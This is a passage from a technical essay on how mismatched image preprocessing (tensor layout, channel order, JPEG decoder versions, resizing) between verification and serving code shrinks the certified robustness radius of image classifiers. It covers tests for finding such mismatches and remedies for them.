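As with the exchanged red and blue weights, a correct conversion preserves the certified radius, provided that the serving code supplies arrays in the layout the converted network takes. Let T be the transpose from NCHW to NHWC, f the verified network and f′ the converted one. Some converters change the input layout, so that f′(Tx) = f(x). Others keep the old layout and put a transpose inside the network, so that f′(x) = f(x). Programs on phones and chips often pass images as a plain block of memory and check only its size. An 8-bit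 224 × 224 image takes 150,528 bytes in either layout, so this check does not detect a wrong layout.

Conversion can also go wrong inside a network. The convolutional part of VGG-16 outputs 512 planes of 7 × 7 values, which are flattened into a list of 25,088 and passed to a fully connected layer with about 103 million weights. In NCHW, the list starts with all 49 values of the first plane. In NHWC, it starts with the first value of each plane. A converter that changes the layout therefore has to reorder that layer's weights. If it copies them unchanged, the shapes still match, but the network computes a different function. Many later classifiers avoid this problem because they average each plane to a single number before the fully connected layer.

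Existing measurements of conversion faults do not single out layout. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) converted MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3 between PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite. Several converted models crashed, and in the worst case the converted network labelled every image differently from the original. All three networks average each plane before the last layer, so the experiment could not reveal the weight-order fault that can affect VGG-16.

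The same group then built a repair tool, first called Fix-Con. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which compares the original and converted networks' labels for the same images and then looks for the cause of any difference. The tool fixed 462 of 755 detected faults (61%) and fully repaired or significantly improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions. A significant improvement is enough for a developer who wants better accuracy, but a certificate needs the converted network to compute the same function as the verified one, apart from rounding. Matching labels on test images would not establish this, because two networks can agree on every test image and differ on other inputs.

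*An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) catalogued faults that developers reported in mobile apps and how they fixed them. Shape and size errors are one of its categories of model conversion faults, and correcting the declared shape of an input or output is one of nine common repairs. In one case, every reply to a developer's report suggested correcting the input shape, but none of the suggestions worked, and upgrading TensorFlow solved the problem.

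Silent layout faults are probably underrepresented in collections of this kind, because developers ask for help when a converter stops with an error or the results are plainly wrong. A reshape that the converter accepts produces no error message.

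## Finding a mismatch and accounting for it

A wrong input pipeline usually runs without errors, so a team has to look for the mismatch. A few lines of code can catch gross mistakes such as swapped channels, but the team has to compare whole arrays to learn how much of a certified radius is left.

### Checks on a single array

The simplest check compares an array's shape, number type and range with what the network expects. It catches a four-channel image, 16-bit values divided by 255, and most forgotten transposes, but misses any error that doesn't change these properties. In *Reading Image from torchvision and cv2 is not same*, a PyTorch forum user loaded a picture with both torchvision and OpenCV. Both arrays held 8-bit values in the shape 3 × 500 × 375, but the values differed.

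A range check works best on a test picture with a pure black patch and a pure white one, because the correct minimum and maximum are then known exactly. If the network takes values from −1 to 1 and black arrives as 0, the code has scaled to the wrong range. On an ordinary photograph, the same mistake only makes the image look washed out.

A pure red picture, (255, 0, 0), tests the channel order. With ImageNet's normalisation constants, a PNG file of this colour should give these values:

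| Pipeline | First channel | Second channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.25 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| Channels swapped before normalisation | −2.12 | −2.04 | 2.64 |
| Channels swapped after normalisation | −1.80 | −2.04 | 2.25 |
| Channels correct, constants reversed | 2.64 | −2.04 | −2.12 |

All four rows differ, so the picture also shows where the fault is in the code. A JPEG version also tests the colour conversion. It should decode to about (254, 0, 0), while a decoder that wrongly uses the BT.709 coefficients gives (255, 25, 0). The test can miss a mix-up between limited and full range, because red is at the top of the scale and clipping hides the error.

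A uniform image looks the same after rotation, resizing or chroma upsampling, so testing orientation and layout requires an asymmetric image, such as one with a differently coloured mark near each corner. Each of the eight ways to turn or mirror a square image puts the four colours in a different arrangement. The marks should lie inside the central square so that cropping doesn't remove them. The team also needs a second copy of the file with an EXIF orientation tag, to test whether the code applies the tag.

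Debian's *test_image.py*, a copy of the tests for torchvision 0.24.1, uses random pixels to test orientation handling. It saves a 256 × 257 image as PNG and as JPEG with every orientation value from 0 to 8, then compares torchvision's output with Pillow's. Random pixels are enough for a program to detect any wrong orientation, and coloured corners would also let a person see which one was applied.

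### Comparing whole arrays

In the next test, the team runs a set of reference files through the verification code, stores the final arrays, and compares every other pipeline's output with them value by value. A thousand 224 × 224 colour images take about 150 MB as 8-bit values. The comparison should report the L-infinity and L2 distances in the certificate's units, rather than only pass or fail, so that the mismatch can be subtracted from the certified radius.

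The choice of files decides what the test can find. Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, in *Know Your Library* (2022), decoded the same JPEG files with every version of the libjpeg library since 1998 and with one version of libjpeg-turbo, using 1,000 colour and 1,000 greyscale images. With default settings, the colour results fell into three groups:

- libjpeg 6b and libjpeg-turbo
- libjpeg 7 to 9
- libjpeg 9a and later

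From version 7 on, libjpeg enlarges the colour planes as part of the inverse cosine transform instead of filtering them afterwards. The greyscale results were all identical, so a greyscale reference set would have shown no difference. Colour files without chroma subsampling would not have revealed the difference between the first two groups. At the default transform setting, libjpeg 6b and libjpeg-turbo differed only on files in the rare 4:4:0 format, which halves the vertical colour resolution. Varying the JPEG quality from 50 to 100 didn't change the grouping. A useful reference set therefore needs several chroma formats more than several quality levels. It also needs the unusual files the product may receive, such as CMYK or Display P3 images.

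Existing test suites often apply a looser standard than a certificate requires. The torchvision tests accept a JPEG decoder if its output differs from Pillow's by less than two levels on average, and they apply the same limit between the CPU and GPU decoders. This limit is sensible for catching a broken decoder, but the red border in the chroma example would pass easily because it changes some values by 28 levels while the average change is only an eighth of a level. Even a red-blue swap would pass on an image whose red and blue values differ by less than three levels on average. For PNG files, the tests require exact equality when torchvision returns the stored channels and allow a difference of one level when it converts them.

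A team can compare arrays by their hashes, which means sending a few dozen bytes instead of the whole array. If two hashes match, the displacement for that file is zero and the certificate keeps its full radius. If they differ, they don't show how far apart the arrays are, since changing a single level and rotating the picture both produce an unrelated hash. Normalised values can differ in their last digit between processors, so it's better to hash the 8-bit array before normalisation and check the normalisation separately.

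When two arrays differ, an image of their difference helps to find the cause. In the difference images in *SysNoise*, which have their contrast stretched to the full range, decoding differences are scattered irregularly or gathered around edges, and resizing differences are mostly at edges and corners. A shift across flat areas points to a colour profile, the wrong brightness range or the wrong normalisation constants.

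### Replaying data through a reference pipeline

ML-EXray, the tool that Qiu and colleagues built for phone apps, automates much of this work. The developer adds logging calls to the app, which record the output of each preprocessing step and the inputs and outputs of the network. ML-EXray then runs the same data through a reference pipeline on a workstation, in three stages:

1. It compares the accuracy of the two pipelines.
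2. If the app is less accurate, it compares their outputs layer by layer. A difference already present at the network's input points to preprocessing.
3. It runs assertions, small functions that each test for one suspected fault.

ML-EXray has built-in assertions for channel order, resizing, normalisation and orientation. The channel order assertion compares the app's array with the reference array. If they differ, it swaps red and blue in the app's array and compares again. If the arrays then match, the fault is in the channel order. Checking preprocessing took four lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it. Logging added at most 3 milliseconds per frame and used about 4 MB of memory.

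A team that relies on certificates has to change this procedure. It should run the other comparisons whatever the accuracy comparison shows, because a displacement can use up a certified radius without changing any prediction. It also needs a different measure for the layer comparison, because ML-EXray divides the root-mean-square error by the range of the layer's output, which gives about 1% for the red border even though the largest change there is 28 levels.

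The published channel assertion is too strict because it uses NumPy's allclose function, whose default tolerance is far below one level. It is also too lenient because it reports nothing when neither of its comparisons matches, which happens if the app swaps red and blue and also uses a slightly different decoder. Qiu and colleagues tested one preprocessing error at a time, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the assertions work when there are two at once.

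The reference pipeline can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues supply ready-made reference pipelines for common models because, they note, app developers often have to write their own from scratch and may repeat the same mistaken assumptions. For a certificate, the right reference is the code that produced the centres of the certified regions.

| Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and range | Wrong number of channels, wrong scaling, many missing transposes | Channel swaps, reshapes, decoders, resizing |
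| Pure red image | Channel swaps, misplaced constants, reshapes | Orientation, resizing, chroma upsampling |
| Asymmetric image | Rotation, mirroring, exchanged height and width | Small numerical shifts |
| Stored reference arrays | Any difference on the chosen files, with its size | Differences on other kinds of file |
| Hashes | Any difference on the chosen files | The size and cause of the difference |
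| Replay with assertions | The cause, if an assertion exists for it | Faults shared with the reference, some combined faults |

### From a measured displacement to a claim

Suppose a network has an L-infinity certificate of radius 2/255 for each image, and the product should withstand an attacker who changes each value of the served array by up to one level. The team decodes a sample of files with both pipelines and records the largest difference between corresponding values.

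| Largest difference, in levels | Remaining radius | Attacker's one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/255 | Covered, with one level to spare |
| 1 | 1/255 | Just covered |
| 2 | 0 | Not covered |

The middle row has no margin for rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the distance between two scaled pixel values can exceed 2/255 in the last digit, so a careful team would certify a slightly larger radius, such as 2.01/255.

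For a file in the sample, the subtraction completes a proof because the team has both arrays and can compute the exact distance between them. The team can use that file's own displacement, which is often smaller than the maximum. For any other file, the maximum is only evidence that the displacement is no larger. If the team samples 500 files at random from the product's normal traffic, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all files in that traffic exceed the largest displacement in the sample. That allows almost 6,000 exceptions in a million images. Lowering the limit to one file in 10,000 takes a sample of about 30,000.

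This calculation fails if the traffic changes, for example when a new phone starts saving photographs with a different colour profile. It also doesn't apply to an attacker's files, because they aren't a random sample. An attacker can look for the file on which the two decoders disagree most, such as one with a checkerboard in its colour planes.

### Bounding the displacement for every file

A worst-case bound would cover hostile files too. Rounding is simple enough to bound by hand. If two numbers differ by at most t, their rounded values differ by at most t rounded up to a whole number.

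Take two decoders that read the same coefficients from a JPEG file with full-resolution colour. Assume that each computes Y, Cb and Cr to within less than half a level before rounding. The two unrounded results then differ by less than one level, and the rounded ones by at most one. If both decoders use the same colour conversion formulas, red can differ before its own rounding by at most

1 + 1.402 = 2.402 levels,

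green by 1 + 0.344 + 0.714 = 2.058, and blue by 1 + 1.772 = 2.772. After rounding, the limit is three levels for each colour. Bilinear resizing with the same code on both sides can't enlarge it, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. Bicubic resizing can, since some of its weights are negative.

An 8/255 certificate would therefore still have a radius of 5/255 for every such file, while a 2/255 certificate would have no radius left. The bound is of little use in L2 even here, because a difference of three levels in all 150,528 values is a distance of 4.6, more than twice a large certified radius.

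The assumption about half a level is the hard part to prove, because an approximate cosine causes an error proportional to the coefficient it multiplies. No 8-bit picture produces a coefficient above 1,024 in size, but a hostile file can contain much larger ones. A proof would have to analyse the decoder's code and probably require the decoder to reject such files.

For chroma upsampling, the same reasoning gives a bound too large to be useful. Where the triangle filter mixes four stored colour values, the three farthest from the pixel have a combined weight of 7/16. If those three are at one end of the scale and the nearest is at the other, filtering and copying differ by 112 levels in Cr or Cb, which changes red by 156 levels or blue by 198. Photographs rarely come close to this, because it requires neighbouring colour samples at opposite extremes. A bound for a single file could use the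 colour steps in that file, but anyone who has the file can decode it both ways and measure the displacement directly.

### Remedies for small shifts

The most direct remedy is to use the same decoder build and settings in training, verification and serving. Matching version numbers isn't enough, because the transform and upsampling method also have to match. When Beneš and colleagues switched to the floating-point transform, the library versions fell into six groups by output instead of three. The team should prefer the accurate integer transform, since floating-point results can vary between machines.

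Using a common decoder can slow down image loading. Going by the benchmark from Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, a team that keeps Pillow everywhere loses little speed on large camera photographs and more on smaller files, though the difference matters mainly if the graphics processor has to wait for images. A phone app would also have to ship its own decoder instead of using the operating system's.

A fixed build also becomes outdated. According to PyTorch's *decode_jpeg* documentation, torchvision's image decoders have been deprecated since version 0.29 and will be removed in favour of a separate package, TorchCodec. A team that standardised on them must either stay on an old version, without future security fixes, or switch and compare its reference arrays again.

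Resizing needs the same care as decoding. In *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, a user of PyTorch's forum applied one torchvision transform to the same ImageNet photograph twice, first as a Pillow image and then as a tensor, and got different results. According to PyTorch's documentation, torchvision uses slightly different downsampling code for the two input types. A reply in *What is ViTImageProcessor doing?*, on Hugging Face's forum, explains that resizing methods have no exact equivalents across frameworks, so Hugging Face can't always remove the differences when it imports a model.

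Another option is to store the decoded arrays, as Wang and colleagues did for ImageNet-S. Training and verification then read identical values, and other researchers can check a certificate at exactly the same centre. The drawback is storage, since the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs would take 720 GB uncompressed if each had 500 × 375 pixels. Storing arrays also doesn't help with a new image from a user, which the serving code still has to decode.

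Certifying the array that the serving pipeline produced eliminates the displacement. This takes little work for a fixed test set, because the team exports the arrays from the phone or server once and gives them to the verifier. The resulting certified accuracy applies to the product. Doing the same for every live image requires a fast verifier, but it also covers altered files. If the certificate around an altered file's array has radius ε, and the attacker moved the serving pipeline's output by no more than ε, the model assigns the clean image the same class.

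The last remedy keeps both pipelines and certifies a larger radius to cover the difference. In the example above, covering a two-level decoder difference and a one-level attacker requires a radius of 3/255. Certified accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows, and training for robustness also lowers clean accuracy. In *SysNoise*, adversarial training reduced the variation in a ResNet-50's accuracy across systems from 1.07 to 0.42 points, but lowered its clean accuracy by 19.2 points. Training on several decoders avoids that loss but does not reduce the difference between the decoded images.

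Another option is to move preprocessing steps into the verified network, as some services do with resizing. Qiu and colleagues note that EfficientDet, an object detector, already contains its preprocessing. Including a JPEG decoder would be much harder because of its variable-length codes and rounding.

### When the values are in the wrong place

These remedies suit pixel differences of a few intensity levels. A red-blue swap, a rotation or a scrambled layout changes a typical photograph too much for any reasonable perturbation radius to cover, so the only fix is to correct the code.

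| Remedy | Small numerical shift | Reordered values |
|---|---|---|
| One decoder build | Removes it, if the settings match | No help if the reordering happens later |
| Stored arrays | Removes it between training and verification | No help if a program reads them in the wrong order |
| Certifying the served array | Removes it | Valid proof about a scrambled picture |
| Larger radius | Covers it, at a cost in accuracy | Out of reach |

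A team should rule out reordering before it subtracts anything from a radius. A more tolerant version of ML-EXray's assertion would try all six channel orders in all eight orientations and compute the root-mean-square difference for each of the 48 combinations. If one combination reduces the difference from 40 levels to less than one, the code contains that reordering, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the decoder or the resizing rule. A similar trial can test for a reshape used in place of a transpose. The team can measure the small remaining displacement only after correcting the reordering, so it has to repeat the comparison with the reference arrays.

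### Recording the pipeline

Software that loads pretrained models now records part of the input pipeline. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, each model comes with a configuration file that holds the image size and normalisation settings, according to the version 5.12 documentation page *Image processors*. The user's own code decodes the image before this step. The page's examples use Pillow to open one image and torchvision to open another.

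The configuration file doesn't fully determine the later steps either. Transformers has two backends for resizing and normalising, one built on torchvision and one on Pillow, and it defaults to torchvision if that's installed. Hugging Face keeps the Pillow backend for older models, for users who need "exact numerical parity with the original implementation", while newer models support only torchvision. Four older models, including Idefics3 and SmolVLM, use Lanczos resizing, which torchvision versions up to 0.27 replace with bicubic. For these models, the default backend depends on the installed torchvision version. Installing or upgrading a package can therefore change a network's input even if the product's own code stays the same.

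Hugging Face warned users of "minor differences in outputs" when it moved to the faster processors. A user of vLLM, a program for serving language models, quotes the message in *What means “using a slow image processor?*. The message does not include a distance for these differences, so a team with certificates has to measure one.

A fuller record takes little space. In their benchmark, Iglovikov and Kosarevsky list the version of every Python package, the version and build number of libjpeg-turbo, and a hash of the dataset. A record for a certificate would add the decoder settings, the resizing rule, the normalisation constants, the channel order, the layout and a hash of each centre. Anyone with the file, the serving code and the hash of the centre could then check whether the product receives the array that the verifier analysed.
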